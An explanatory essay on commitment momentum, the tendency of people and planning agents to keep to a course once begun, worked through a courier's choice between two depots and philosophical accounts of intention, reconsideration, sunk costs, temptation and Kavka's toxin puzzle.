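# Commitment momentum: why a plan under way is harder to stop than to continue

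## What it means for a plan to be harder to stop than to continue

Commitment momentum is the tendency of an agent to keep to a course of action once it has begun, even when it would not choose that course afresh. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025), a review of the psychology of goal pursuit, gives the everyday examples of people finishing races despite bad injuries and staying in their own queue while the next one moves faster. Computer programs that make and carry out plans can show the same tendency, as can agents that run on language models. Stopping here means that the agent changes its own course. Intervention from outside, as when a dispatcher calls a driver back or an operator switches a program off, raises other problems.

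A courier has one parcel, which either of two depots would accept. Delivering it to depot A is worth 10 units to her, and delivering it to depot B is worth 12. The depots are equally far from her starting point, so if she knew of both at the start, she would pick B. But she knows only of A and sets off for it. Halfway there, she learns of B. Driving on to A may not be a mistake, even though she would have picked B at the start.

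### Asking before and after the choice

A common test for momentum is to offer people the same options before and after they choose, and see whether having chosen changes their answer. Holton and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Chu and Schulz that comes close to isolating this effect. Adults and children chose between two goals that they would later have to pursue. Some learned what each goal would require before they chose, others only afterwards. Those who had already chosen a goal persisted strongly with it after learning what it would require, although nobody had yet put anything into either goal.

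The courier's case is messier because she has been driving, so the depots are no longer equally far away. Comparing her answer at the start (B) with her answer halfway (A, if she drives on) doesn't separate the effect of choosing from the effect of driving. A cleaner comparison is with a second courier who never chose A, placed at the same spot with the same parcel, fuel and promises to keep. If the second courier would turn for B while the first drives on, the earlier choice accounts for the difference.

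Being under way can also make an agent too quick to quit. *Over and Under Commitment to a Course of Action* compares decisions to continue a search made along the way with plans made in advance. People who decided as they went searched longer than the planners when most steps brought a gain, and gave up sooner when steps often brought a loss. The proposed explanation is that a recent loss prompts people to re-examine a plan to continue, and a recent gain prompts them to re-examine a plan to stop. A test for momentum therefore has to allow for the possibility that being under way makes an agent stop sooner.

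### Intentions, plans and two kinds of cost

An intention is a state of having settled on doing something, and it guides both conduct and further planning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes an intention from a predominant desire by its element of commitment. *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng et al., 2023) draws a similar distinction, based on behavioural evidence that people spontaneously form committed plans that keep conflicting desires from affecting their actions. The courier may want lunch more than she wants anything at depot A and still be settled on going to A first.

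A plan is an intention together with the steps for carrying it out, and the agent often fills in those steps as she goes. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1992) gives the example of a traveller who intends to fly home on Sunday but still has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. The plans he has already made narrow what he has to think about. He can take a cab or a bus, but the afternoon limousine clashes with a meeting he has also planned.

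Reconsidering an intention means reopening the question of whether to keep it, and the answer may be to keep it. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, distinguishes this from revision, which is changing the plan once reconsideration has led to a different answer. In his example, someone with train tickets and a hotel booking for a Broadway musical in New York hears that a favourite artist will play in the Washington area. The news may lead her to reconsider the trip, but she has to cancel the hotel only if she then prefers the concert. An observer who sees no change of plan can't tell whether she reconsidered and kept it or never reconsidered at all.

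The courier's miles involve both a sunk cost and a switching cost, which are easy to confuse. A sunk cost is time, effort or money already spent that no present choice can recover. The fuel that took her halfway to A is gone whether she turns or not, so it gives her no reason to do either, though experiments on past investment have found that people often treat such spending as a reason. A switching cost is what an agent loses or spends, from now on, by changing from the current plan to another. The courier faces one because the miles behind her have put her near A and far from B. "I've come this far" can therefore be a good argument if she means that A is now close, but it is a bad one if she means that the fuel would otherwise go to waste.

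### The inequality

Write V(A) and V(B) for what the two deliveries are worth to her from now on, leaving out the cost of changing over. Write c for the switching cost: the extra driving, the call to cancel at A, and any damage to her name there. Write b for the commitment bonus, which is whatever extra weight A has only because she chose it, beyond its future value and beyond the switching cost. She keeps A when

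V(A) + b ≥ V(B) − c.

Suppose that turning round reduces her payoff by 3 and that b is 0. Then A gives her 10 and B gives her 12 − 3 = 9, so she rightly stays with A. She would have picked B at the start, and neither choice is an error.

Suppose a link road reduces the cost of turning to 1. B now gives her 11 and A gives her 10, so a courier with no bonus turns. If she compares the two and still drives on, A must carry a bonus of at least 1. In cases like this, "she is sticking to it because she chose it" begins to explain something that the road map doesn't.

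The inequality can be rearranged as V(B) ≤ V(A) + b + c, which also implies a gap between starting and stopping. At the starting point, with nothing chosen and nothing to undo, she picks B if it is worth more than 10. Halfway to A, with c at 3 and b at 0, she turns to B only if it is worth more than 13. If B is worth between 10 and 13, the right choice depends on whether she has already set out for A. This dependence of the best or actual choice on what the agent is already doing is called hysteresis, and it makes the threshold for starting differ from the threshold for stopping.

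*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) models an agent whose plan fits the world less and less well as disruptions accumulate. It proves that when revising carries no penalty, it is never worse than continuing with an ill-fitting plan. When every revision carries at least some fixed penalty, continuing is best as long as the misfit is small and the goal is still worth having, and the agent keeps executing a plan it would never pick from scratch. Tewari calls this pattern commitment hysteresis. The proof shows that such persistence can be optimal, but it gives no evidence that any particular agent persists for that reason.

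The bonus b and the switching cost c enter the inequality only as a sum, so the courier's choice doesn't show how large each one is. Someone who knows the value of both depots and watches her compare them and drive past the turning can infer only that b + c is at least 2. Raising the value of B until she turns doesn't separate the two by itself. If she turns only once B is worth 13, she could have a bonus of 2 and a turning cost of 1, or no bonus and a turning cost of 3. Anyone who wants to show that an agent persists too much therefore needs a separate measurement of c.

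That measurement is hard to get for people, since some of the effort of switching is mental. Holton and colleagues note that moving from one mental representation to another (in their example, from the steps of a lasagne to the steps of a curry) takes effort, and that some of the apparent bias toward persisting may come from avoiding that effort. In that case, an experimenter who counts only points or minutes will record part of c as b. A true b adds nothing to what this delivery is worth, but a disposition to favour chosen goals might still be justified if it improves results over many deliveries.

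### Whether to look at all

So far the courier has known both values, but usually she would have to find them out. Suppose she has only a message naming another depot, B, and to learn more she must pull over, ring B and check the roads, which loses her 0.5. She thinks there is a 0.3 chance she would learn that B is worth 12 and that turning loses her 1, in which case she would turn, for a net gain of 1. Otherwise she would carry on to A as before. The expected gain from looking is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, which is less than 0.5, so she is right not to look. Looking would become worthwhile if the chance rose above 0.5, or if the chance stayed at 0.3 and the gain rose above about 1.7.

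The courier can be right not to call and still lose by it. Three times in ten, calling would have led to a better option, worth twice what the call would have cost. Bratman sorts such cases by what reconsidering would in fact bring. In one class, the change would be an improvement, but too small to justify the effort of reconsidering. The courier doesn't know which class she is in when the message arrives, so she has to go by the odds.

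Looking can be useless even when it is nearly free. If turning costs 3 and she knows that B can't be worth more than 12, no answer from the depot could change her course. Tewari gets the corresponding result for an agent deciding whether to measure the damage to its plan. The measurement has value only if different findings would call for different actions.

Working out these odds takes thought, and an agent that worked them out in full at every message would save nothing. As Cariani points out, deciding when to reopen a question has to take less effort than deliberating about it again. If a quick check could always predict the outcome of deliberation, there would be no need to deliberate, so a useful check will sometimes leave closed a question that deserved another look.

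An agent can thus persist with no commitment bonus and no switching cost. It never gets as far as the comparison.

### An action in motion

Suppose finally that she has looked, compared A with B, and chosen B. She is in the outside lane of a fast road, and the turn-off is half a mile ahead. She can continue to A without changing what she is doing, but to go to B she must signal, brake and cross two lanes before the turn-off. If she acts too late and misses it, she will have further to go back, so c will have risen and A may by then be the better choice.

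The inequality shows which option she favours but not whether her movements follow, so it does not capture this source of persistence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits John Searle with distinguishing an intention for the future from an intention in action, which operates while the agent is acting. An agent can give up a plan for next week by changing her mind, but to give up something she is already doing, she must also change her movements.

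Holton and colleagues report that people who scored higher on trait apathy, usually understood as a lack of will to act, persisted too long with a sequence of actions in a recent sequential decision task. This suggests that people can have trouble stopping a plan without having trouble continuing it. The reviewers interpret the result as difficulty in starting a change to ongoing behaviour. An association in a single task is weak evidence for this, and the same people may just as well have failed to notice that it was time to stop.

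The driver may have continued to depot A for any of four reasons: she never reconsidered, changing course was too difficult, A had become more attractive because she had chosen it, or she didn't turn in time. We can tell these causes apart because different interventions affect them. A red light that gives her time to read the message helps only if she hadn't already looked at it. A link road makes changing course easier. Having the second courier drive removes A's added appeal without making the change of route any easier, while an earlier sign for the turn-off helps a driver who has already decided to turn. More than one cause may affect the same trip.

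Philosophers have asked mainly about some of these. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, sets out three supports that Bratman gives for keeping to one's intentions. Acting on an intention changes the world so that continuing makes more sense, reconsidering uses up limited resources, and people rely on habits that favor leaving settled questions alone. The changed world belongs in c, and the other two supports bear on whether to look. The list doesn't include a bonus for the chosen option or the lane the van is in. Bratman was asking what makes stability reasonable, which is a narrower question than what produces it.

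### Other names for it

"Commitment momentum" is a label for the whole phenomenon, not a settled technical term. Authors write about inertia, stability, persistence or perseveration, and don't always mean the same thing. In his early work, Bratman used "inertia" and "stability" interchangeably. Makowski objects that inertia is passive, whereas an agent can keep a plan stable by actively reassessing it. Computational models of choice often represent the tendency as a parameter called "stickiness" or "over-staying", which modellers treat as a nuisance to correct for.

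Some papers use "momentum" more narrowly. In *Building momentum*, Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) use it to mean the value that a goal gains as progress toward it accrues, which is one possible ingredient of b. In *Psychological Momentum*, Iso-Ahola and Dotson (2016) use it to mean runs of success that make further success more likely. Their claim is about performance, not about whether people find it hard to stop.

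The physical comparison doesn't by itself explain why a plan persists, and it misleads in one respect. A moving body needs no force to keep moving, but a plan lapses unless someone keeps acting on it. The courier, for example, has to keep steering and burning fuel to reach A. We can also weigh a body before pushing it, whereas the only evidence of a plan's "mass" would be the persistence that the word was supposed to explain.

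## How a decision closes a question

After deciding on depot A, the courier treats the question of where to go as answered, and so drives past the turning without reading the message about depot B. Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) gives the most influential account of how a decision can close a question in this way. Bratman began with intentions about the future and asked why people form them when they could decide what to do as each occasion arises.

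### Settling a matter early

Bratman's first answer is that deliberation takes time and attention, and people are often short of both when they have to act. A courier who works out her stops over breakfast can give them more thought than one who chooses at each junction. His second answer is that people have to coordinate with each other and with their own later activities. The staff at Depot A can keep a loading bay free for her only if they know she is coming, and she can promise to collect her daughter at five only if she knows roughly where she will be.

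Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, imagines an agent free of the first of these problems. It deliberates instantly, with full information, and its outlook never changes. It still needs time to carry out its projects, but it can work out what to do next at every moment, so it doesn't need to decide anything in advance or even remember what it intended.

Settling a question is different from expecting a certain outcome. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a case in which people who can steer your behaviour tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will go, but you haven't decided to. The paper tentatively suggests that deciding means committing yourself to changing something in the world, rather than affirming something about yourself. A courier who thinks "I'll probably end up at A, I usually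 do" has not closed the question.

Once she has closed the question, her intention affects what she does and how she thinks. When she sees that it is time to act, she normally acts, or at least tries to.

Until then, like Bratman's traveller with his Sunday flight, she has to work out the means in time and keep them consistent with her beliefs and other plans. A long lunch across town would make her miss her slot at A, so she never considers it as an option. If she must refuel on the way, she still compares petrol stations by price and queue. Bratman says that intentions supply "framework reasons", which help determine the options an agent considers. Their force comes from how well this kind of planning satisfies the agent's desires overall.

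### Why going on is the default

A person can therefore think hard about a plan all day without considering whether to keep it. The courier takes the delivery to A for granted as she answers each question on the road (which petrol station, which entrance, where to park), and each answer brings the delivery closer. She can continue without deciding again to go to A. To decide to stop or to choose B, she would have to reopen the question of where to go, because her plan excludes B as a possibility.

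Plans can also end without anyone reopening them. People forget what they meant to do, and Bratman mentions that in an earthquake he might drop a plan to play bridge without reconsidering it, but he sets such cases aside. Makowski thinks they are too common in travel, business and politics for a theory of planning to ignore. He proposes a further norm of "plasticity", a readiness to change the steps of a plan, or even its goal, as the surroundings change.

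An agent can reopen part of a plan without reopening the rest. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman, 2017) describes a law student who switches from criminal law to tort law without questioning the law degree. The courier can likewise change her route and keep her destination.

New information doesn't always reopen the question. If the courier learns that depot A has burned down, she can't rationally go on intending to deliver there and has to think again. If she learns that the queue at A is shorter than usual, she has another reason to go. Bratman is most interested in information that counts against a plan without ruling it out. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert, then finds at the door that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can afford them, or hears on the way that a string quartet is playing nearby. Either fact might have changed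 his choice earlier in the day, but Bratman denies that he must always choose again on learning it. Bratman contrasts this with Donald Davidson's remark that an intention is like "an interim report" on what seems best given what one now knows. On that view, the earlier choice no longer favours the theatre once the person's knowledge has changed.

The philosopher Richard Holton describes the difference as a threshold for reopening an intention, which is higher than the threshold for forming it. Holton's threshold determines whether the courier compares the depots again at all. It is separate from the 13 units that B had to be worth before she would turn round halfway, which determined the depot she would prefer once she compared them. Holton gives his threshold a larger role in resolutions, the intentions people form to resist temptation.

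In *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, Alonso (2024) argues that an intention alone is easily abandoned. He imagines someone doodling in a coffee shop for no reason, who stops when a pleasant neighbour comes in. In another version the neighbour is obnoxious, and she keeps doodling so that he won't notice her. When her spouse then suggests leaving to run an errand, she asks to stay a little longer, although a few minutes earlier she would have gone at once. Alonso concludes that commitment consists of an intention together with reasons that the agent endorses and considers strong enough to outweigh some of the reasons against it. He also describes two students who intend to go to law school. Claire wants to defend vulnerable people, and turns down a holiday to prepare for the entrance exam. Harold is following a family tradition, and he takes the holiday and gives up law.

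Claire's case is weaker evidence about closed questions than it seems, because she may have compared the holiday with law school and found law school better, as she would have before deciding. Bratman separates this kind of stability from the kind he wants to explain, because an intention that would survive reconsideration owes its stability to the reasons for it. The idle doodler is better evidence, since she has no reasons that could keep her drawing, and almost anything makes her stop. But nobody is relying on her doodle and no other plans of hers depend on it, so her case lacks most of what makes a settled intention useful in Bratman's account.

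### Keeping the answer

A question stays closed only if the agent still has the answer when she needs it. Ferrero describes a remembered intention as a kind of summary that lets her use the conclusion of earlier deliberation without recalling the arguments. He argues that she would be irrational to drop the intention when she has little time to think, remembers it correctly and believes it is still warranted, unless she adopts another that she thinks is equally well supported.

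The courier needs a way to know that her decision is still warranted without deliberating all over again. Ferrero suggests that she compares her present circumstances with those in which she decided. If she knows no more now than she did at breakfast, and has less time to think, she has no reason to expect a better answer from a second attempt. Usually she won't make this comparison explicitly, but will rely on a general sense of whether anything important has changed.

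Grünbaum argues in *Memory and Commitment to Do* that long-term memory must preserve the commitment itself, as a dormant state that becomes active again, and not only the content of the decision. Someone who breaks off assembling an Ikea wardrobe to have lunch can come back and carry on without deciding again to build it. If he remembered only that he had been building one, he would still have to decide whether to continue. Grünbaum compares such a person to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who can't form new long-term memories and leaves himself written notes. When Shelby reads "Find him and kill him", he can't tell whether it records an intention, something he has already done or an order meant for someone else. Storing the notes in his head wouldn't help, because he would still have to interpret each one and decide what to do about it.

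But Shelby's trouble comes partly from having lost everything else that would help him understand the note. A courier who reads "A, 2 p.m." in her own diary knows who wrote it and why, and will normally just go. Grünbaum's claim about diaries and reminders is limited to agents with no such internal memory, and the argument rests on imagined cases. Grünbaum, Oren and Kyllingsbæk (2021) come closer to describing a mechanism in *A new cognitive model of long-term memory for intentions*. They model retrieval as a partly random race between stored intentions that might be relevant. If they are right, a person can fail to make a phone call she promised that morning without having reconsidered it, because another intention came to mind first.

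### Three routes to reconsidering or not

In the 1987 book, Bratman distinguishes nonreflective, policy-based and deliberative "(non)reconsideration". He puts "non" in brackets because a person can reopen the question or leave it closed in any of these three ways.

On the nonreflective route, a person keeps or reconsiders a plan out of habit. The courier reads a message about roadworks near A and drives on without asking herself whether they are a reason to reconsider. If the message had mentioned a fire, the same habits might have made her pull over at once.

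In the policy-based case, she applies a general rule. She may have decided long ago not to consider other depots once the van is loaded, so when the message about B arrives, she recalls the rule and leaves the message unread.

She takes the deliberative route if she stops to ask whether reopening the question is worth the trouble. The earlier comparison of a 0.3 chance of gaining 1 with a loss of 0.5 from looking is an example. It was about whether to think about the depots at all, and didn't settle which depot was better.

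Bratman thinks that people seldom deliberate in this way, and that anyone who did so regularly would get "hopelessly tangled up". This makes most nonreconsideration hard to assess. We can check the courier's reasoning if she worked out the odds, but if she simply drove on, there is none to check, so Bratman assesses her habit of not reconsidering instead.

### Judging a habit by its results

In Bratman's account, a habit of reconsideration is reasonable if its expected long-run effect on satisfying the agent's rational desires exceeds some appropriate threshold, even if it isn't the best habit she could have. If the courier had good reason to form her intention, and a reasonable habit has kept her from reconsidering it, then she is reasonable in still having it and in acting on it. Bratman calls this a two-tier account because her reasonableness in a particular case depends on the habit,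 which is in turn assessed by its consequences.

Suppose the courier gets a hundred messages a year like the one about B and habitually ignores them. Looking at a message loses her 0.5 units. In thirty cases it would bring a gain of 1 unit, and in the other seventy nothing. By ignoring them all, she saves 35 units on the seventy useless messages and forgoes a net 15 on the thirty useful ones, which leaves her 20 units ahead of a courier who always looks.

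Today's message is one of the thirty. She ignores it, delivers to A and ends up half a unit worse off than if she had looked. By Bratman's standard she was still reasonable both in not looking and in driving on. One bad result does not count against her habit of not looking, but a different pattern of results would. If sixty messages in a hundred were useful, always looking would leave her 10 units ahead. If she could tell at a glance from the sender's name which messages were useful, she would do better still by opening only those.

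The calculation leaves out other people. Bratman notes that if he knows you rarely reconsider a lunch appointment, he will be readier to make one and to go out of his way to keep it. Similarly, someone starting a book can more easily justify the early sacrifices if he trusts himself not to use each new doubt as an excuse to stop. A good habit may therefore be firmer than the effort of thinking alone would justify. Reconsidering too readily can also do harm. In a passage that Makowski quotes from the 1987 book, Bratman imagines being so alert to dangers that a smog warning makes him reconsider a trip to the library. This might sometimes protect him, but it might also leave him fearful in a way that damages his long-term interests.

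The account is harder to defend when the agent can see that her habit is about to give a bad result. Suppose the whole message appears on the courier's dashboard: B is worth 12, and a link road has cut the cost of turning to 1. She can see without pulling over that turning would be better. If she drives on because ignoring messages is a good habit, she seems to be making the mistake that J. J. C. Smart called "superstitious rule-worship". Smart was attacking the moral theory that we should judge rules by their consequences and actions by whether they follow those rules. He asked why someone who accepts a rule only for its good consequences should follow it when breaking it would plainly have better ones.

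Bratman limits what habits can justify. When it is obvious to an agent that changing her plan would be worth the trouble of reconsidering, and she has no special reason to distrust her own judgement, she is obliged to reconsider. The courier should therefore turn. Bratman doesn't argue for this limit by claiming that any good habit includes an exception for obvious cases, because he can't be sure that habits with the exception always have better results.

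Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows a drawback of this limit. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin will make you sick but won't kill you, and the money arrives in the morning, before you have to drink. In Edward McClennen's version, a machine also tests whether you are capable of carrying out the intention. You get the money if you would stick to such plans even after the reasons for acting have gone, but not if you would reconsider in obvious cases. McClennen concludes that you should form the intention and then drink. Bratman disagrees, because by the afternoon drinking would only make you sick.

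McClennen would have the stronger argument if long-run results were the only standard. Bratman adds his restriction because, without it, an agent who has to justify both her habits and her individual acts would be holding that a habit is good because of its results and that she should follow it now despite the results of doing so. He accepts that the restriction may not be needed when one party chooses the habits and another acts on them. For example, he suggests that someone designing a planning program can build in whichever strategies of reconsideration do best over the long run.

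### The snowball effect

Even if the courier reopened the question at every mile, she would usually find it harder to give up on A as she went on, because she would be closer to A and other people would have begun to count on her arrival. Bratman later called this the snowball effect.

Halfway to A, turning round would lose her 3 units. Suppose this loss comes entirely from extra driving and has grown evenly from zero at the start. A third of the way along, the loss is 2 units, which exactly cancels B's advantage of 12 over 10. She should turn if she hears of B before that point and drive on if she hears of it later.

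Now suppose that before leaving she promised the clerk at A to take a return load, and that breaking the promise would lose her 1. Continuing then becomes the better choice after only a sixth of the way. If the message arrives a quarter of the way along, turning wastes 1.5 of driving, so B would give her 10.5 without the promise and she should turn. The promise lowers that to 9.5, so she should keep going. Her other plans also make B harder to assess, because she has to work out what would happen to the return load and anything else she has arranged around A. The snowball effect therefore makes switching less worthwhile and can also make reconsidering take more effort.

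This differs from the sunk-cost effect, although the two are easy to confuse because the fuel she has spent and what she would lose by turning both increase with the miles. Suppose that she has driven for half an hour round a ring road and is now as far from A as from B, with no promises to anyone. She should choose B, and if the half hour still inclines her towards A, she is counting a sunk cost. Now suppose instead that a ferry has carried her van most of the way to A free of charge, before she has spent anything on the trip. She has no sunk cost, but she has a good reason to deliver to A because it is close.

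Makowski objects that the snowball effect can do harm as well as good. He describes a businessman, Mark, who plans to merge his company with another and considers no alternative. Mark prepares his employees, begins the administrative changes and pays for advertising. The other company then finds a better opportunity and withdraws, and Mark's company suffers huge losses. The example doesn't refute Bratman, who claims only that acting on an intention may make it more sensible to continue. But it shows that preparations make continuing better only while the goal remains within reach, and that someone in an unstable setting should be careful about how much she builds on a single plan.

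Ferrero distinguishes the snowball effect from a rational requirement to stick to one's intentions just because one has them. The courier's nearness to A and her promise to the clerk are reasons to continue because turning away now would mean a longer trip and a broken promise. A second courier who had never chosen A but was at the same spot with the same promise to keep would have the same reasons to go there.

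## Whether a past decision is a reason to go on

If the courier's decision to go to A is itself a reason to go there, she has grounds for giving A some commitment bonus b. Otherwise, she should weigh A exactly as a courier who never chose it would. Most philosophers who have written on the question deny that deciding creates a reason, though some make exceptions for ties, temptation or past sacrifices.

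### The bootstrapping objection

The usual argument against treating intentions as reasons comes from Bratman's 1987 book. Broome named it the bootstrapping objection in *Are Intentions Reasons?* (2001). Suppose you have no reason for or against doing something, and you decide to do it. If intentions are reasons, you now have one reason in favour and none against, so you ought to do it. Broome finds it implausible that merely deciding could have this effect.

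The result looks worse when the act is foolish. Suppose the courier is still at her starting point and can choose between A, worth 10, and a depot C, worth 7. If intending to go somewhere adds 4 to its value, then mistakenly deciding on C raises its value to 11 and makes it the right choice. A smaller weight reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With a weight of 1, she could still justify going to any depot worth more than 9 by deciding to go there.

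Some philosophers accept that intentions can be reasons. Brunero reports in *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection* that Schroeder and Korsgaard think intending an end gives a person a reason to take the means to it. Scanlon and Chang think an intention makes a difference only when the agent has sufficient reason for each of several options and conclusive reason for none. On this "tie-breaker" view, the courier can't justify C by choosing it, but if two petrol stations are equally good, choosing one gives her a reason to stay with it.

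Brunero argues that a new version of the objection applies to both views, while Piller (2013), in *The Bootstrapping Objection*, argues that every version of Broome's objection fails. The petrol station example doesn't settle the question, because if the courier drops her choice, she has to choose again for no benefit. Avoiding that small effort would explain why she should keep her choice.

### Coherence without a reason

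If intentions aren't reasons, their strong influence on what a rational person does next is puzzling. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, uses the example of the Queen, who intends to catch a plane at ten. She believes she will catch it only if she is awake at six, and that she won't be awake at six unless she intends to be. If she doesn't intend to be awake at six, she is irrational, even if the trip is pointless.

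According to Broome, rationality requires her to satisfy a conditional: if she intends to catch the plane and has those beliefs, she intends to be awake at six. She can satisfy it by planning to get up or by giving up the flight, so it doesn't follow that she has a reason to get up. Joseph Raz had argued that if we have reason to satisfy the whole conditional, then anyone who intends the end has reason to take the means. Broome rejects this inference, which resembles a known fallacy. It is necessarily true that if someone is a widow, she has been married, but it doesn't follow that a particular widow has necessarily been married, since she might have stayed single.

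The requirement is weak when applied to the courier. If she believes that a toll bridge is the only way to reach A, she can't coherently intend to deliver there and refuse to pay the toll. But she would be just as coherent if she gave up delivering to A as if she paid. Broome's requirement can therefore explain why she keeps working out the details of her plan, but it doesn't give her a reason to keep the plan.

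A further question is whether a person has any reason to be coherent. Raz thought we have reason to be rational agents in general, because of what rational agents can achieve, but may have no reason to satisfy a particular requirement of rationality on a particular occasion. Broome was agnostic, and admitted that his earlier use of "ought" had been careless on this point.

Kolodny (2005), in *Why be rational?*, goes further and denies that there are reasons to comply with rational requirements as such. Contrary to Broome, Kolodny argues that some of these requirements leave the agent only one way to comply, so a reason to comply with them would bring bootstrapping back. On Kolodny's view, the pressure we feel to be coherent comes from our beliefs about what we have reason to do. If the courier believes she has good reason to go to A, she feels pressure to pay the toll because of that belief,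 and the pressure ends when she gives the belief up.

This works well when she comes to think B is better. It is less clear what to say about someone who can't tell which option is better, picks one, and still feels she ought to stay with it.

### Two options that neither beats

Bradley's *Pick the sugar* gives the example of choosing between a scuba diving holiday and a safari when you find their virtues impossible to compare. If the two were exactly tied, £1 off the price of either would settle the choice, but because you can't compare them, even a larger discount may leave you unable to say which you prefer.

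Suppose a traveller is choosing between a diving holiday and a safari, and £100 off either wouldn't decide it for her, but £1,000 off would. She books the diving, and the travel agent lets her change her booking as often as she likes for £100 each time. She switches back and forth ten times, then goes diving, having paid £1,000 in fees. This is worse than going diving without the fees, and also worse than going on safari without them, because a £1,000 difference is enough to decide between the two holidays.

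Each change looks permissible on its own. Each time, the traveller was choosing between one holiday and another that cost £100 more, and £100 wasn't enough to decide between them. She was right to ignore the fees she had already paid, because they were sunk.

She can avoid this loss without treating her first booking as a reason to keep it. If she expects to keep changing her mind, she can see that switching gains her very little, so it is prudent not to start. She could also follow a rule never to take a holiday that is worse than one she has already turned down. She could then change once to the safari, but not back, because diving with £200 in fees is worse than the diving holiday she gave up. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives a formal choice rule that protects agents from losses of this kind without requiring them to rank all their options. To follow a rule like hers, the traveller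 has to remember what she has turned down, but she doesn't have to give any weight to what she once intended.

It is still hard to say why she should follow the rule at the last change, when she has already paid nine fees and only £100 is at stake. A defender of the rule can point to its results over the whole series, as Bratman does when defending habits of not reconsidering. Someone who thinks that only the future counts will answer that the series is nearly over.

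Support for a norm of stability that goes beyond prudence has to come from a case where someone changes his mind once and loses nothing by it. Bratman discusses a young man from an essay by Jean-Paul Sartre, who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. He decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. Each time, he acts on something he values and doesn't think the other side outweighs it. Bratman still thinks that by "shuffling" between the two, the young man governs his life over time less fully than if he had stayed with his mother.

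The argument compares one person acting over time to people acting together. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they do it partly through the other's intentions, and that their plans fit together. Someone who decides in the morning how to handle an evening interview, and then follows that plan, is similarly related to herself. In the morning she anticipates her evening intention, and in the evening she carries out her morning one. Bratman compares this to generations of cathedral builders, where earlier builders influence later ones but not the reverse. The young man who shuffles breaks this connection, although he may keep it at a higher level if both choices carry out a standing plan to take duties of loyalty seriously.

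This gives him a reason to stay only if he cares about governing his life over time. Bratman argues that planning agents normally have this concern and that it is worth having, but he accepts that it may not settle the choice. When two options are hard to compare, adding something to one can leave them just as hard to compare, as £100 did with the holidays. In *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, Altner (2021) argues that Broome's requirements can't explain how an intention settles such a choice, and so wants a firmer requirement of stability over time.

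The ten fees are strong evidence that people who can't rank their options need some way to stop changing, but they don't show that a single free change is a failing. Many people would see nothing wrong with a young man who reconsiders a terrible choice and changes his mind. Bratman's case for a norm of stability depends on those people being at least partly wrong.

### Temptation

In cases of temptation, the agent can rank her options, but the ranking changes and later changes back. Bratman imagines someone who knows in the morning that she will want to drink heavily at a party that night, and that she would regret it afterwards. She resolves to have one glass. Suppose that in the morning she values an evening with one glass at 10 and heavy drinking at 4. At the party she values them at 6 and 8, and the next day she again values them at 10 and 4.

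In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Richard Holton answers that she should avoid reopening the question at the party. She made the resolution to withstand the very inclinations she now has, and they are likely to distort her judgement if she thinks again. If she does reconsider, she will conclude that drinking is better, and can then keep her resolution only by acting against her own judgement. A habit of not reconsidering resolutions under temptation lets her avoid that conflict, and Holton thinks it can be rational to have the habit and to rely on it.

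Bratman agrees that this is often a good strategy, but thinks that people sometimes do reconsider and can still reasonably hold out. A side bet made in the morning would help through the snowball effect, because drinking would then lose her money, but she may not have made one. She could also try to bring her present ranking closer to those she has before and after, but at the party she thinks those rankings are mistaken. This adjustment would also make no use of her earlier resolution.

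Bratman appeals instead to the same concern for governing one's life over time. If this concern adds a weight w to keeping the resolution, she can stop at one glass without acting against her judgement when 6 + w is at least 8. With a weight of 3, keeping the resolution outweighs drinking more by 9 to 8. With a weight of 1, she drinks more, and Bratman accepts that such cases occur. The extra weight looks very much like a justified commitment bonus, because it comes from her having made the decision.

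### The toxin puzzle and resolute choice

A bonus of this kind could also lead her to do something pointless. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire pays you for intending to drink a toxin, and the money arrives before you have to drink it. *Kavka's toxin puzzle* (Somers, 2010) reproduces the original wording from 1983. Kavka forbids tricks such as hypnosis or hiring someone to punish you if you don't drink.

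If the money is worth 100 to you and the illness loses you 5, the payoffs are:

| | You drink in the afternoon | You don't drink |
|---|---|---|
| You intended to at midnight | 95 | 100 |
| You didn't intend to | −5 | 0 |

In both rows you do better by 5 if you don't drink the toxin. You know this at midnight, so you expect not to drink it, and it is hard to see how you could intend to. You therefore lose the 100, because you wouldn't give up 5 when the time came to drink.

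McClennen and David Gauthier defend resolute choice, on which a rational agent adopts the best plan available and carries it out even when a later step looks bad by itself. Gauthier's test is whether, when the time comes, carrying out the plan leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. Drinking gives you 95, and without the plan you would have had 0, so you should drink. On the opposing view, you should judge a choice only by what follows from it. By the afternoon you keep the million either way, so drinking loses you 5 and not drinking loses you nothing.

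An example in Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* seems to support the resolute side. A neighbour who is going away offers you thirty dollars now to mow his lawn for the next ten weeks. Mowing wasn't worth the effort before you agreed, but we wouldn't normally call you irrational for doing it afterwards, even though you already have the money. However, your neighbour is relying on you, and you would owe him the mowing even if you had agreed without intending to do it. Your reason to mow therefore seems to come from the agreement, whereas in the toxin puzzle you have promised nobody that you will drink.

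Gauthier's test also gives an awkward result at the party. If the guest applies it using the values she has there, keeping her resolution gives her an evening worth 6. If she had never made the resolution, she would be drinking heavily, which she now values at 8. She should therefore drop the resolution and drink the wine, just as an agent who applies the test this way would drink the toxin.

Bratman wants to reject both results. He proposes a no-regret condition, under which you consider how you would regard the decision at the end of the plan, looking back with knowledge of what you believed when you made it. The guest would be glad to have kept to one glass and would regret having abandoned her resolve. The person who drank the toxin would regret it, because the money was already safe. The concern for governing one's life over time therefore supports keeping the resolution at the party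 but does not support drinking the toxin. Bratman consults the later view because the plans themselves extend that far. People resolve to drink less partly because of how things will look tomorrow.

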